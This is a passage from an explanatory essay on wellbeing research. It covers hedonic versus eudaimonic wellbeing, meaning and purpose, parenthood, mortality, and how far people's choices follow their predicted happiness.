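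The wording of questions can hide this overlap. Goodman and colleagues describe how a team led by Longo first found a latent correlation of .76 between positive feelings and positive functioning. Most of the questions about functioning were negatively worded, while most of those about feelings were not, and people tend to answer negative statements differently whatever their subject. When the team repeated the study using only positively worded questions, the correlation rose to .97.

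Statistical method makes just as much difference. The studies with the highest figures used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher assigns each scale to one factor in advance. For instance, self-acceptance counts only as eudaimonic, although people who accept themselves are usually also satisfied with their lives. This overlap can enter the model only as a higher correlation between the factors. Exploratory methods let a scale belong partly to both factors and have usually given latent correlations between .36 and .60. Keyes and colleagues used both methods on random halves of their sample and got .45 with the exploratory method and .84 with the confirmatory. Neither figure is definitive, because the correlation depends on whether the overlap in a scale like self-acceptance belongs to one kind of wellbeing or to both.

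Defenders of the distinction between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing point out that the two are associated with different circumstances. In the study by Keyes and colleagues, education correlated .20 with eudaimonic wellbeing and only .07 with hedonic wellbeing, while older people scored higher only on the hedonic measures. Some people also scored in the top third on one kind and the bottom third on the other. Those with the higher eudaimonic score tended to be younger, better educated and more open to experience. The existence of such people is weak evidence by itself, since random error would put a few respondents in opposite thirds. When Goodman and colleagues looked for distinct types of people in their data, they found only groups with high, middling and low overall wellbeing.

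Another reply is that two things can be highly correlated without being the same. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and reading ability are closely correlated because both increase with age. Martela (2025) argues in *What is positive psychological functioning?* that happiness and satisfaction show how a person is doing, whereas needs such as autonomy and competence help to explain why. If meeting these needs causes happiness, we would expect measures of the two to be closely correlated. In *Wellness as healthy functioning or wellness as happiness*, Ryan and Huta (2009) similarly defend eudaimonic ideas as a source of hypotheses about which goals and ways of life are good for people. They accept subjective wellbeing as one indicator of wellbeing but think that treating it as the whole of wellbeing would make research less productive.

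Martela's distinction is sensible, but it makes the eudaimonic scales more a guide to the causes of wellbeing than a rival measure of it. The category is also very loose. Martela and Sheldon (2019) counted 45 ways of measuring eudaimonic wellbeing, which used 63 different concepts in total. Whether eudaimonic wellbeing is distinct from happiness depends on which of these a researcher chooses.

Biological studies have not settled whether eudaimonic and hedonic wellbeing are distinct. Baselmans and Bartels (2018), in *A genetic perspective on the relationship between eudaimonic –and hedonic well-being*, compared genetic data on eudaimonic wellbeing from about 108,000 people with data on hedonic wellbeing from about 222,000. The two had an observed correlation of .53 and a genetic correlation of .78, so most of the genetic influences on one also affect the other. *Psychological Well-Being and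 the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity* reports that a pattern of gene activity linked to adversity was weaker in people with higher eudaimonic wellbeing, and that hedonic wellbeing had no separate association with it. But *More Questions than Answers*, a reanalysis of related work, found little support for dividing the questionnaire used to support such claims into hedonic and eudaimonic parts.

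For a person who keeps their own records, a total score from Ryff's scales would probably add little to a good measure of happiness. A purpose score might add more. In the data of Keyes and colleagues, after the same rough correction for random error, self-acceptance correlated with life satisfaction at about .75, compared with .41 for purpose. Someone satisfied with their life probably accepts themselves, but is much less certain to have long-term aims.

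### Poor countries and rich ones

Satisfaction and meaning diverge most clearly when countries are compared. In 2014 Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener analysed Gallup data from 132 nations, where interviewers had asked people whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Life satisfaction was much higher in rich nations, but more people in poor nations said their lives had meaning. Part of the difference in meaning was explained by poor nations being more religious, and this remained true after Oishi and Diener took account of education, birth rates and individualism. Nations where fewer people reported meaning also had higher suicide rates.

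The result fits Frankl's view that people can find meaning in terrible conditions. It also gives desire theorists and hedonists a reason not to treat the sense of meaning as a summary of how well people are living, since people in the poorest countries are more likely to go hungry and to lose a child. But like Gallup's questions about feelings, the question allowed only yes or no, so it can't distinguish a moderate sense of meaning from a strong one. People in different countries may also set different standards for an "important" purpose.

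More recent data suggest that life evaluation and meaning do diverge. The Global Flourishing Study, which surveys more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, reported in 2025 that several rich countries scored well on life evaluation and financial security but relatively poorly on meaning.

This comparison doesn't show that the person choosing between the two jobs would find life more meaningful by turning down $60,000, because countries differ in religion, family size and much else that a pay cut would leave unchanged. It is more useful to someone thinking of leaving a close religious community for a richer country. They might correctly predict that they would place themselves higher on the ladder, but overlook a loss of meaning that the ladder question doesn't measure.

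### Activities and children

Pleasure and purpose also differ across the activities of a single day. In a 2009 study, Mathew White and Paul Dolan asked people to reconstruct the previous day and rate each episode for how pleasant and how rewarding it was, including whether it felt worthwhile and meaningful. Work and time with children ranked higher for reward than for pleasure, while watching television ranked higher for pleasure.

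Suppose a parent rates an hour of television 7 for pleasure and 3 for being worthwhile, and an hour of helping a child with homework 5 and 8. The homework scores two points lower for pleasure but five points higher for being worthwhile. A parent who recorded only pleasure would conclude that they should watch more television. Dolan later argued that people feel purpose from moment to moment, and that a happy life contains a mixture of pleasure and purpose. On that view, the second rating makes the record of experience more complete. Wolf and Metz would add that the ratings still don't show whether the activities are actually worthwhile.

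Having children is the best-known case of a supposed conflict between happiness and meaning. Baumeister and colleagues describe a "parenthood paradox" in which most people want to be happy and most want children, but having children often makes people less happy. They explain this by proposing that people also want meaning. Among the parents in their survey, those who spent more time looking after children found life more meaningful (.21) but were no happier (−.06). Among people without children, time spent on childcare was unrelated to happiness or meaning.

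These are also partial correlations. If happiness and meaning were as closely related among parents as in the whole sample, the ordinary correlation between childcare and happiness would be about .09, which would mean that parents who did more childcare were slightly happier. The evidence Baumeister and colleagues cite for the paradox includes a 2003 meta-analysis by Jean Twenge and others, but that was about satisfaction with marriage. Parents may become less satisfied with their marriage after having a baby and still be happy with their lives as a whole.

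Records of daily life give better evidence of a downside to raising children. In a 2004 study by Kahneman and others, 909 working women in Texas reconstructed a day, and looking after their children ranked below watching television, shopping and cooking for positive feelings, and only slightly above housework. But Katherine Nelson and colleagues reported in 2013 that parents had more positive feelings, and a greater sense of meaning, when caring for their children than during their other activities. The results may differ partly because of which moments count as childcare. For example, a parent who eats dinner with their children may record the hour as eating, and only the tantrum afterwards as childcare.

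Comparisons between parents and other people are also mixed. After adjusting for income, marriage, health and similar differences, Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone found in 2014 that Americans with children at home rated their lives much the same as those without. The parents reported more stress and more joy. Subtracting bad feelings from good ones would largely hide this, making a day with a lot of both look like a calm one. Rescaling could also hide a real gain, as the corrected German scores after the birth of a child suggested.

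Deaton and Stone stressed that people usually choose whether to become parents. If those who want children have them and those who don't mostly avoid it, parents and non-parents could both do well and have the same average wellbeing. Equal averages therefore wouldn't show that having a child makes no difference to anyone. Someone who has always wanted children, or never wanted them, could lose a great deal by relying on the average.

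### Psychological richness

Oishi and Erin Westgate proposed in 2022 that a psychologically rich life is a third kind of good life, alongside a happy life and a meaningful one. A psychologically rich life contains varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. Someone who has moved between countries, changed careers and survived some disasters might score high on richness, even if they were often miserable and never served a cause.

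Some events seem to affect psychological richness scores but not happiness or meaning scores. Oishi and his colleagues found that students who spent a term abroad afterwards described their lives as psychologically richer, but not happier or more meaningful. People with psychologically rich lives also tend to report stronger emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant, and to be more open to experience.

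Oishi and others also asked people in nine countries which kind of life they would choose if they could have only one. Most chose a happy life, while 14% to 39%, depending on the country, chose a meaningful one and 7% to 17% chose a psychologically rich one. In a separate study, they asked people to think of their greatest regret. About 28% of Americans and 35% of Koreans said undoing it would have made their lives psychologically richer, rather than happier or more meaningful.

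Only a minority chose richness, but if even one in ten people would knowingly give up some happiness and meaning for an interesting life, a method that predicts only happiness and meaning will advise them badly. On a desire theory, richness would be part of what makes their lives go well. A hedonist can reply that these people are mistaken, or that they expect an interesting life to be more enjoyable in ways that a happiness question doesn't measure.

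It is too early to say that richness is a third component of wellbeing in the same sense as the others. Measures of richness raise the same statistical questions as measures of eudaimonic wellbeing, and they may partly reflect an adventurous personality. Still, a person choosing between jobs might otherwise forget to consider richness. If a third job paid less than the other two and sent them to a new country every year, they might predict a 6 for both happiness and meaning and still have a good reason to take it.

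### Whether happiness leads to purpose

When happiness and meaning go together, it matters which causes the other. Someone who wants to be happy should look for a purpose if having one makes people happier, but the search may do little for their mood if happy people simply find it easier to see their lives as meaningful.

Laura King and colleagues found evidence in 2006 that mood affects the sense of meaning. In a diary study, how good people felt on a given day was the most consistent predictor of whether they called the day meaningful. In experiments, the researchers put some people in a good mood, and those people rated their lives as more meaningful. King attributes this partly to good feelings helping people notice connections and value in their lives. Alternatively, people in a good mood may answer all questions more favourably.

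The experiments call for some caution because they resemble Schwarz and Clore's early studies of mood and life satisfaction, whose effects shrank greatly in larger replications. But if the effect is real, a rise in a person's sense of meaning doesn't prove that they are doing something more worthwhile, since a sunny holiday might raise it as much as a better job would.

A longer study points in the same direction. In *Purpose and Happiness*, Patrick McKnight, Kashdan and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether changes in purpose precede changes in happiness, or the reverse. Petrova (2026) reports in *Happiness appears to lead to a sense of purpose* that they recruited 303 adults, mostly women in their twenties and early thirties. Participants answered four questions about happiness and four about purpose at the start, after six months and after two years. The purpose questions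 asked whether people's plans matched their interests and values.

Happiness and purpose scores were both fairly stable and moderately related. People who were happier at the start had higher purpose scores six months later than their earlier purpose scores would predict, and the same was true between six months and two years. Purpose did not predict later happiness in this way. The researchers suggest that feeling happy gives people the security to explore and commit to a long-term aim, while pursuing the aim involves stress and sacrifices that cancel any gain in happiness.

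This kind of analysis can show an order in time but does not establish cause and effect. Suppose someone begins a good relationship just before the study. The relationship might make them happier at once and lead them to plan a family six months later. Their earlier happiness would then predict their later sense of purpose, although the relationship caused both. The sample was also small, and people in their twenties are often still deciding what to do with their lives.

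Older people have shown nearly the opposite pattern. In one long-term analysis, older adults' sense of purpose predicted changes in their life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings and depression, generally more strongly than those measures predicted changes in purpose. When the researchers compared each person with their own usual level, a rise in purpose came before a rise in life satisfaction and good feelings, but not before a fall in bad feelings or depression. Perhaps purpose matters more to happiness after retirement, when work no longer supplies it. It may also be that neither pattern holds for people in general.

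In the largest recent study, researchers questioned each person only once, so the results don't show the direction of the link between feeling good and finding life meaningful. *Радость и смысл жизни связаны в 69 странах* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian medical news report, describes the survey, which covered 18,672 people, mostly students, in 69 countries. In every country, people who felt more pleasant emotions had a stronger sense of meaning. The relationship was weaker in Africa and the Middle East, and sadness and fear went with a greater loss of meaning in countries that value happiness especially highly.

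The George Mason result is at least reassuring for people who are unsure what to do with their lives. They don't have to find a mission before they can be happy, and spending a year on friendships and enjoyable work might be a reasonable way to find one. People who already have a demanding aim have less reason to expect it to make them happier, and would do better to judge the aim on its merits.

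### Purpose and mortality

A longer life is valuable on nearly any theory of wellbeing, if the extra years are good. Cohort studies, which question a group of people and then follow them for years, have repeatedly found that people with a stronger sense of purpose are less likely to die during the study.

*Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate?* reviews several studies of purpose and mortality. Among 1,236 older Americans, each standard deviation increase in sense of purpose was associated with a 40% lower death rate over five years. A meta-analysis of several cohorts found that people with a high sense of purpose had a 17% lower risk of death than people with a low one. At that ratio, if 100 out of 1,000 people with a low sense of purpose died over some period, about 83 out of 1,000 people with a high one would.

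The differences in mortality are largest between people with the most and the least purpose. Alimujiang, Wiensch and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Life Purpose and Mortality Among US Adults*, followed 6,985 people over 50 and found that those with the lowest purpose scores died at about 2.4 times the rate of those with the highest. *Sense of Purpose in Life and Subsequent Physical, Behavioral, and Psychosocial Health* covers 12,998 older Americans. Over four years, the quarter with the most purpose had a 46% lower risk of death than the quarter with the least, and the two middle quarters had risks 19% and 26% lower than that bottom quarter. Both analyses use the same national survey, the Health and Retirement Study, so they are not independent confirmations.

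The main difficulty is that illness can both reduce a person's sense of purpose and shorten their life. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people with little purpose and 1,000 with a lot, purpose has no effect on survival, but 300 people in the low-purpose group are seriously ill at the start, compared with 100 in the high-purpose group. Over five years, 30% of the ill people and 5% of the healthy people die. That makes 90 + 35 = 125 deaths in the low-purpose group and 30 + 45 = 75 in the high-purpose group. The difference in initial illness alone gives the high-purpose group a 40% lower risk of death, the same reduction as for the older Americans in the review.

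Poor health seems to go with less purpose. *Linking Sense of Purpose and Multiple Markers of Health in Older Adulthood* (2025) followed 11,390 people for 12 years and found that, for every health marker studied, people in better health had a stronger sense of purpose. The markers included grip strength, which doesn't depend on people's opinion of their own health.

Researchers have tried to deal with this problem in several ways. Koizumi, Ito and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of Having a Sense of Purpose in Life*, studied *ikigai*, a Japanese word for what makes life worth living, in people aged 40 to 74. They excluded anyone with a history of heart disease, stroke or cancer and followed the remaining 1,618 people for an average of 13 years. Men with more *ikigai* still had a lower death rate, but women showed no clear difference, and only 77 of them died. The long follow-up helps because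 an undiagnosed illness at the start would cause most of its deaths in the early years.

The four-year analysis of 12,998 Americans accounted for how much purpose people had reported in an earlier survey. This reduces the influence of a long-standing illness, which would already have lowered the earlier score, but not of an illness that began between the two surveys. Someone who developed heart failure in that time might have given up their plans and then died, and the analysis would count this as a death following a loss of purpose.

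The pattern of diseases in that analysis is also puzzling. People with more purpose had fewer strokes and less lung disease, but there was little or no evidence that they had less cancer, heart disease, diabetes or high blood pressure. If purpose nearly halves the risk of death, one might expect it to prevent more of the diseases that kill most people. Purpose might instead help people survive these diseases, perhaps by giving them a reason to take their medicine. Or people with little purpose may already have been frail in ways the researchers didn't measure.

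Studies of the broader sense of meaning have been less encouraging. In a study of 1,361 older Americans covered by the same review, meaning was unrelated to mortality after adjustment for people's ratings of their own health. Perhaps long-term aims matter for survival but a general feeling that life makes sense doesn't. The adjustment may instead have removed the influence of prior health, in which case the results of purpose studies without it may partly reflect prior health too. Or meaning may improve people's health, in which case the adjustment removed part of a real benefit.

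If purpose does lengthen life, the purpose probably doesn't have to be one that Wolf or Metz would admire. The questionnaires measure whether people have aims and a sense of direction, so the string collector would score as well as a doctor.

Alimujiang and colleagues call purpose a "modifiable risk factor", but their study was observational and did not test whether changing people's sense of purpose affects how long they live. To show that gaining a purpose prolongs life, researchers would have to help some people find one, leave others as they were and compare how long they lived. For now, a person whose sense of purpose has dropped for no obvious reason has better grounds for seeing a doctor than for looking for a new purpose in order to live longer.

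## Studies of whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest

People may not always take up an aim in order to be happier. Economists have tested this by asking people which of two options they would choose and which they think would make them happier. If the answers always matched, nobody would need advice to pick the option with the higher predicted wellbeing. When they differ, either people are failing to choose what is best for them, or they want something that the wellbeing question leaves out.

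### Choices and predictions in one survey

The choice between more sleep and more pay comes from a 2012 survey of 2,699 people by Benjamin and colleagues. They questioned 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. The survey used 13 scenarios, though nobody saw every one. On average, people said they would choose the option with the higher predicted wellbeing 83% of the time.

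When the two answers about sleep and pay differed, they nearly always differed in the same direction:

| Group | Same option for both answers | Happier with more sleep, would choose more pay | Happier with more pay, would choose more sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

The Cornell figures leave out the 8% who expected to be equally happy in both jobs. Careless answers could produce a lopsided result like this in one scenario if one question were harder than the other, but they don't explain the pattern across all the scenarios. In each of the seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness, although the difference was not always significant. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% of students gave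 answers that didn't match.

The largest gap came from a more important decision, whether to follow a passion or pursue a more practical career. Among students, 35% said they would be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career, and 3% said the reverse.

People who answer both questions might exaggerate the difference between their answers. To check this, the researchers asked some people only what they would choose and others only what would make them happier. The average gap between choices and predictions shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so asking both questions probably creates some of the mismatches, but not most of them.

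The Cornell students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other aspects raised this only to 41%. A one-point lead in predicted happiness moved a student's choice by 0.46 points on a six-point scale. The next largest effects were 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. A student who expected one option to be a point better for happiness would still lean slightly towards the other if it were three points better for purpose and two points better for status (3 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.48, compared with 0.46).

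These aspects mattered more in some of the decisions students considered important. In the choice between passion and a practical career, happiness accounted for only 24% of the variation, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37%. Predicted happiness would therefore be a good guide to choosing fruit, but someone who used it to choose a career might leave out much of what they care about.

### How medical students rank their training

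People may not do what they say they would do hypothetically. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the same four economists studied a real decision. Final-year American medical students rank the hospital training programmes, called residencies, where they might spend the next three to seven years. A matching system then assigns places using both the students' and the programmes' rankings, and its design gives students almost no reason to misreport what they want.

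The economists surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools who had submitted their rankings but did not yet know the result. For each of their top four programmes, the students predicted how happy they would feel on a typical day, how satisfied they would be with their lives, and where they would place themselves on Cantril's ladder.

Ladder scores matched the students' choices most closely. When two programmes were compared, the one the student preferred had the higher ladder score in 65% of cases, the same score in 18% and a lower score in 17%. Excluding ties, the preferred programme scored higher on the ladder 80% of the time, compared with 77% for life satisfaction and 71% for happiness. These figures are probably too high, since students had just reported their rankings and may have adjusted their predictions to fit. In the 2012 survey too, life satisfaction matched the Denver patients'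 choices better than happiness did.

The predictions were less successful at showing how much students cared about each feature of a programme. Suppose two programmes are alike except that one scores 20 points higher out of 100 for prestige. According to the fitted model, students would prefer the more prestigious programme 62% of the time but would expect to be happier there 50% of the time, the same as if prestige made no difference. Students' choices also gave more weight to what their partners wanted, and less to their own social lives, than any of the three wellbeing measures did.

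Even with these weights wrong, a measure can still usually identify the preferred programme, because programmes that are better in one way tend to be better in others. When one programme is ahead on almost everything, it will score higher under any reasonable weights. The weights matter most when each option has a large advantage over the other, as in the choice between $60,000 and an hour and a half of sleep a night.

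The students' predictions of their happiness after training explain little of the gap. Benjamin and his co-authors collected these predictions to test whether students were accepting less happiness during training in order to be happier later. They asked how happy the students expected to be in the first ten years of their career, in the rest of it and after retirement. They then combined the answers with the predictions for training, using the weights that best fitted the students' choices. The combined measure still gave prestige far too little weight, and overall it reflected the students' priorities less well than the ladder alone.

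### What people would trade happiness for

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, studied a much longer list of 126 aspects of life, from "how happy you feel" to "your children's health". Respondents rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes in two aspects, with everything else staying the same. For example, someone who had rated their family's happiness at 58 and their sense of purpose at 68 might choose between raising the first to 62 and raising the second to 73.

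The researchers used these choices to estimate marginal utility per point, which is how much a person values one more point of something, given how much of it they already have. If *M* is the marginal utility of an aspect and *d* is the number of points by which it would rise, a person should choose the first change when

*M*₁ × *d*₁ > *M*₂ × *d*₂

Someone who has no preference between 2 more points of family happiness and 8 more points of excitement values a point of family happiness four times as much as a point of excitement. Respondents are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers estimated marginal utilities from how often people chose each change, and scaled the results so that the average across aspects was 1.

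Among parents, children's health scored 67. The rest of the top ten also concerned children, partners and other loved ones. Financial security and people's own health ranked high too. Happiness, life satisfaction and similar survey measures scored only about 1.6 to 2.

The figure of 67 is imprecise. Changes in the survey ranged from 1 to 8 points, so no respondent chose between one point of their children's health and 67 points of something else. A ratio that large depends on chains of comparisons and on assumptions about why people answer inconsistently. The ranking is more reliable, because it hardly changed when the researchers compared typical differences between people instead of points.

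The abstract of the May 2025 version gave a sample of 3,358 people who made over a million choices, but that version's main estimates came from the 896 who had answered questions about all 126 aspects. The revised abstract gives 896 people and over half a million choices, which describes the main analysis more accurately. It also softens the conclusion. The first version suggested that modern theories of wellbeing may overemphasise happiness and life satisfaction. The revision says that happiness, life satisfaction, the ladder and meaning are all important, but that people put the highest value on family, money and health.

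The revision also gives a range of estimates to allow for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. In the first version, Benjamin and colleagues asked people whether someone might play down how much they wanted each aspect because admitting it would look bad. The least embarrassing aspects, such as children's health, had a predicted marginal utility about 15 times that of the most embarrassing, such as having a higher income than other people. Yet embarrassment explained only 15% of the variation in the estimates (on a logarithmic scale), and adjusting for it left the ranking much the same. Feeling generous and doing one's duty also ranked near the bottom, whereas people trying to look good would be expected to rank them higher. A full adjustment would probably overcorrect, because parents who know they are supposed to care about their children's health usually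 do.

A more serious difficulty is that it is unclear what it means to change one aspect and nothing else. If life satisfaction is a person's judgement of such things as their family, health and work, then raising it while all of these stay the same improves only the judgement. People could reasonably put a low value on that and still find their satisfaction a useful summary of how their lives are going. Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to change only one aspect. A parent who imagines a healthier child probably imagines being happier too, so some of the value they give to the child's health may reflect the value they place on their own happiness.

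Benjamin, Heffetz and Kimball's earlier study of about 4,600 Americans used a similar method and found high marginal utilities for happiness and life satisfaction, as well as for family, health and security. The newer study's low weight on life satisfaction is therefore less certain than its high weight on family and health.

### Happiness against health

In a 2017 study, Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos asked 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between two lives, one high in subjective wellbeing but low in something else, and the other the reverse. Most British respondents preferred the life high in wellbeing to one high in income, family, career or education. But only 29% to 43% chose wellbeing over health, depending on whether the researchers described wellbeing as happiness, satisfaction or feeling that life is worthwhile.

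The preference for wellbeing over family seems to conflict with the results of *What Do People Want?*, but people may answer differently about a whole life than about a few points of a child's health. The preference for health over wellbeing also depends on the survey. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked about 4,000 people to choose between two equally long lives, one with high wellbeing and poor physical health and the other with low wellbeing and excellent physical health. About half the answers favoured high wellbeing (50% of British answers and 54% of American ones). People were more willing to give up health to be happy than to be satisfied with life or to feel that what they did was worthwhile.

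The strongest predictor of people's choices was their own physical health. Those in poor health were over 30 percentage points more likely to choose the life high in wellbeing for themselves than similar people in excellent health. Healthy people may choose health because they can't imagine being happy while ill, and so don't believe the description of the other life. To test this, Adler and colleagues told a random half of the respondents that many people with a chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This raised the share of choices for high wellbeing by only about 5 percentage points in Britain and 6 in the United States. A few sentences may not change long-held beliefs about illness, but the small effect is some evidence that many people value health for more than the happiness they expect from it.

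### Risk in life satisfaction

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 British adults to choose between a certain life and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. The possible lives ranged from having a well-paid job one loves and a close family to being too ill to work and always lonely. Participants also rated their satisfaction with each life. Most were averse to risk in life satisfaction, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower average score to avoid the chance of a very low one.

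For example, suppose the person choosing between the two jobs thinks the better-paid job's odd hours are equally likely to suit them, giving a life satisfaction of 9, or to wear them out, giving a 2. The job with more sleep would certainly give a 5. The better-paid job has the higher average score, at 5.5. But if the person values each outcome by the square root of its score, the better-paid job is worth (√9 + √2)/2, or 2.21, and the job with more sleep is worth √5, or 2.24, so they should take the job with more sleep.

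This caution may be reasonable. A person might care more about avoiding misery than about becoming very satisfied. They might also use the scale unevenly, so that the three points from 2 to 5 represent a bigger improvement than the four from 5 to 9. In that case, the cautious choice would give them the highest average satisfaction after all.

The strength of this aversion depends on how researchers measure it. Cooper and colleagues found even stronger aversion to low scores when the gambles were about society as a whole. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, report that, on these results, raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth only about 2% to 13% as much as raising someone from 2 to 4. They also asked 2,068 British adults directly how important it is to help people at different points on the scale. If raising someone from 2 to 3 counts as 100, the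 median answer for raising someone from 9 to 10 was 49. About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense to them, and they gave no extra weight to people with low scores, so the median among those who understood may be lower than 49.

### Mistakes or other values

People often choose things that make them less happy than they had hoped because they mispredict how they will feel. Such mistakes can't explain why someone would choose an option they *expect* to make them less happy. In the surveys of Cornell and medical students, each person drew on the same information and beliefs for both their choices and their predictions. Suppose a student wrongly believes that an extra $60,000 would make them much happier. They will predict a higher score for the better-paid job and also choose it, so the false belief doesn't by itself create a mismatch between their answers.

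Christopher Hsee and colleagues argue that people also make the mistake of giving too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, because choosing on that basis seems rational. This could explain why respondents in the 2012 survey favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions. Poor self-control could explain other mismatches. When Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose, 28% of the answers differed from the option they said they would choose.

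Only 7% of the students said that any mismatches between their choices and what they expected to make them happiest were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained that they cared about the happiness of family and friends, or were giving up short-lived happiness for a long-term goal. Purpose, control, family and status still helped to explain people's choices when the researchers left out cases that suggested poor self-control.

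People who overvalue money might defend their choices too, so the 7% figure doesn't rule out mistakes. But Hsee's explanation fits some of the evidence poorly. A sense of purpose is no easier to count than happiness, and a medical student who gives up some happiness so that their partner can live in a better city probably isn't doing so because the partner's wishes are easy to measure. Mistakes probably explain some of the preference for money, but values other than happiness better explain the weight people give to purpose and to those they love.

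No theory of wellbeing implies that accepting less happiness for a partner's sake is a mistake, because these theories are about what is good for the person choosing, and people can also care about others. Purpose and status are more disputed, because desire theorists would count them as good for anyone who wants them and hedonists would not. The surveys show that many people want things besides happiness, but not whether getting those things makes them better off.

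### Errors in predicting feelings

People who choose the option they expect to make them happiest may still be mistaken about which option will. Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. The error they report most often is impact bias, in which people expect an event to affect their feelings more strongly, or for longer, than it does.

In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and others asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure. The academics expected a large difference, but people who had been through the decision within the past few years were about equally happy whichever way it had gone. Gilbert and Wilson suggest that people forget how good they are at making the best of bad news. People also think too much about the event and too little about what else will be happening in their lives. In another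 study, football fans who first described how they would spend the days after a game made less extreme predictions about how the result would affect them.

A 2003 study by Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert followed university students whose housing depended on a lottery. The students expected their house to affect their happiness much more than it did. In making these predictions, they paid too much attention to physical features such as location and too little to the quality of their social lives. Benjamin and his co-authors point out that the same error could make the medical students' choices even worse for their happiness, because those choices gave social life less weight than the medical students' predictions did, and the predictions may already have given it too little.

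Other psychologists think these studies exaggerate the error. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues objected that researchers often ask people how they will feel *about* an event, but later ask how they feel in general. Someone may correctly predict that they will be miserable about losing an election, but still report a good mood a week later because the researcher called during a pleasant lunch. When both questions were about the event, people's predictions were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies that ask the same question both times.

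Levine's objection matters less to someone choosing a job, who needs to know how they will feel in general. If they think only about how pleased they will be with the salary, they will probably overestimate how much happier the salary will make them. Their prediction will be a poor guide whether psychologists attribute the error to the person or to the question.

Impact bias doesn't always lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a person predicts a happiness of 8 in one job and 5 in another, but would actually be at 7 and 6. They would overestimate the difference threefold but still choose the better job. The exaggeration would do harm if they accepted a two-hour commute to get that job because they expected to gain three points, when they would gain only one.

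People need to rank their options correctly, and there is less evidence about how well they do that. A 2012 meta-analysis by Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling found a correlation of about .28 between predicted and actual feelings. People who expected to feel better than others had only a weak tendency to do so. The correlation is across different people facing the same event, so it doesn't directly show how well one person can rank two jobs.

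### Asking someone who has done it

People who distrust their own forecast of how much they will enjoy something can ask someone who has already experienced it. In 2009 Gilbert, Killingsworth and others tested this with speed dating. Women at a university predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a particular man, then rated their enjoyment afterwards. Before predicting, some saw his photograph and profile, while others saw only another woman's rating of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. Predictions based on the other woman's rating had errors about half as large as those based on the profile.

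Most of the women still thought the profile was the better guide. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's assessment of them, gave a similar result. Gilbert's explanation is that people's reactions are more alike than they believe, and that a stranger has actually had the experience a forecaster has to imagine.

The first experiment covered only 25 dates, and the strangers were students at the same university. Someone considering the $140,000 job should look for a person in similar circumstances, such as another parent if they have young children, and ask how that person felt on each of the last few workdays rather than whether they like the job. A general opinion may reflect pride or salary more than how the days feel.

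Jobs also differ from dates in that people can leave. If half of those who take the job can't stand the hours and resign within a year, the ones who remain may all report an 8. Asking more of them won't help, because the hours suit them all. It would be better to ask some who left as well. Even then, the people who took the job may have been unusually good at coping with little sleep. Only an experiment that assigned people to jobs at random would fully avoid this problem.

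A stranger's report is also better evidence about feelings than about values. For example, it can show that people who work odd hours are tired on most evenings, but not how much it matters to a particular person that the extra money would pay for their sister's education.

### What choices cannot reveal

Economists who trust choices more than ratings might suggest studying what people choose when they are well informed. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky point out that this approach is limited because the act of choosing can itself affect wellbeing, through feelings such as guilt, pride or anxiety.

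Suppose someone can go to a concert or a relative's birthday party on the same evening. They would enjoy the concert more, but they would feel guilty about choosing it, so they go to the party. Their choice shows they prefer the party with a clear conscience to the concert with guilt. It doesn't show which evening they would prefer if the decision were out of their hands, for example because the relative had cancelled the party or the concert had sold out. Offering them the choice again wouldn't reveal this, because they would still feel guilty about choosing the concert.

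This is another possible explanation for some of the mismatches in the 2012 survey, which included a choice between a concert and a birthday party. A respondent who predicts that the concert would make them happier may be imagining only the evening, not how they would feel about having chosen it. If so, the party could be the happier choice, and the mismatch would come from an incomplete prediction rather than from valuing duty above happiness.

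Someone who expects to be happier with more sleep but still wants the $140,000 job can look for the same kind of omission by asking what they want the money for and whether they counted that when they predicted their score. If they want it because debt keeps them awake at night, they should redo the prediction and include relief from that worry. If they want it for their sister's education, and would want to pay for that even if it never made them any happier, they can weigh the lower score against helping her and could reasonably accept it.

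## Experiments on pursuing happiness and on making large life changes

People can correctly predict what will make them happier, choose it, and still spoil it by trying too hard to be happy. John Stuart Mill came to believe this after a severe depression in his early twenties. He wrote in his autobiography that happy people have "their minds fixed on some object other than their own happiness", such as helping others or practising an art for its own sake. Henry Sidgwick later named the problem, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism*. If Mill was right, people who use happiness scores to guide their choices may lower their own scores.

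### Happiness as a standard and as an aim

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, explains the paradox by arguing that much pleasure, perhaps most, comes from satisfying desires for things other than pleasure. Chess players, for example, enjoy a win because they wanted to win. If they attend only to how much fun they are having, they care less about the game, and winning gives them less pleasure.

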